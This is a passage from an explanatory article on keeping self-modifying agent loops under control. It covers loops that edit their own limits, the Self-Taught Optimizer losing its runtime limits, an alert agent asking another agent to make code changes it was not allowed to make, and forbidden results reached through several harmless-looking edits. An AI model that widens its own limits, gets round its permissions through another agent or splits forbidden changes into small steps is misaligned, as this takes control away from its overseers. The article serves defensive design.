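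Razzhigaev and colleagues had a similar problem with file locations. Some of their benchmark runs used the operator's own home folder, so the agent could leave task files on the operator's desktop. They gave later runs separate folders, but say that conventions about file paths aren't enough for complete isolation, which requires a stronger sandbox.

A technical restriction also fails if the loop can edit it. Suppose the shop stores the permitted range for retries, 1 to 5, in the same settings file as the retry limit. The loop can change the range to 1 to 20 on Monday and set the limit to 10 on Tuesday without exceeding the range in force. This can happen without any intention to escape control, because if more retries raise the score, the gate will keep a candidate that widens the range and uses the extra retries. An early version of the Self-Taught Optimizer lost its limits on running time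 in much the same way.

The range limits the loop only if it is stored where the loop can't write and can't grant itself permission to write. The same applies to the records and the off switch. Ganesan's kernel logs the agents' tool calls itself instead of relying on their reports. In Ouroboros, the supervisor reads the operator's stop command before the agent handles any message, then ends every process. In Ouroboros's loosest mode, though, the safety of its protected files depends entirely on how well its model reviewers catch bad changes.

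Permissions can leave gaps too. Anthropic's alert agent couldn't change code, but it asked another agent to do it. It would help if models respected limits even when permissions don't fully enforce them.

Microsoft wants to train its models to respect human oversight. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft's overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI, and models must not try to evade human oversight (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

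If the shop's agent followed this code and couldn't edit the refund test, it would report that the test seemed out of date and leave the task unfinished rather than look for another way to make the test pass. That would help in situations the shop hadn't foreseen. But Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training. It plans to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it for models from 2027, so nobody knows how reliably those models will follow it. Training may work better than a sentence in a prompt, but the shop should still lock the test file.

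### Misclassified changes and small steps

Every rule except the first depends on sorting changes or setting limits in advance, and Grazier has good reason to distrust this. Someone can misclassify a dangerous change, and an agent that describes its own changes can make them sound routine. A loop can also reach a forbidden result through several permitted steps. For example, it might add an unused function for sending payments, then a setting that turns the function on, then a line in the prompt about when to use it.

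A team can reduce misclassification by having a program sort changes by the files, credentials and services they touch, ignoring the proposer's description. Anything the program can't classify should go to a person. Some errors will remain. If the program wrongly clears 2% of 500 risky changes a year, 10 will get through. Staff who read a random 5% of the cleared changes would have only about a 40% chance of seeing any of those 10, so they should concentrate on the cleared changes that came closest to being classified as risky.

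Small steps are also a problem for change-by-change approval, because a person who sees three harmless-looking edits on three different days may approve them all. The best protection is to control the result the steps lead to. The loop can't move any money without the payment credentials, however it splits the refund tool into separate edits, and a person can refuse to provide them.

Limiting the loop's credentials does not prevent a slow change in behaviour, because the loop could remove one cautious sentence from the prompt each week without changing any permissions. Replaying old conversations and comparing the responses with those of the last approved version might reveal the change, but only if the missing caution matters in some of those conversations.
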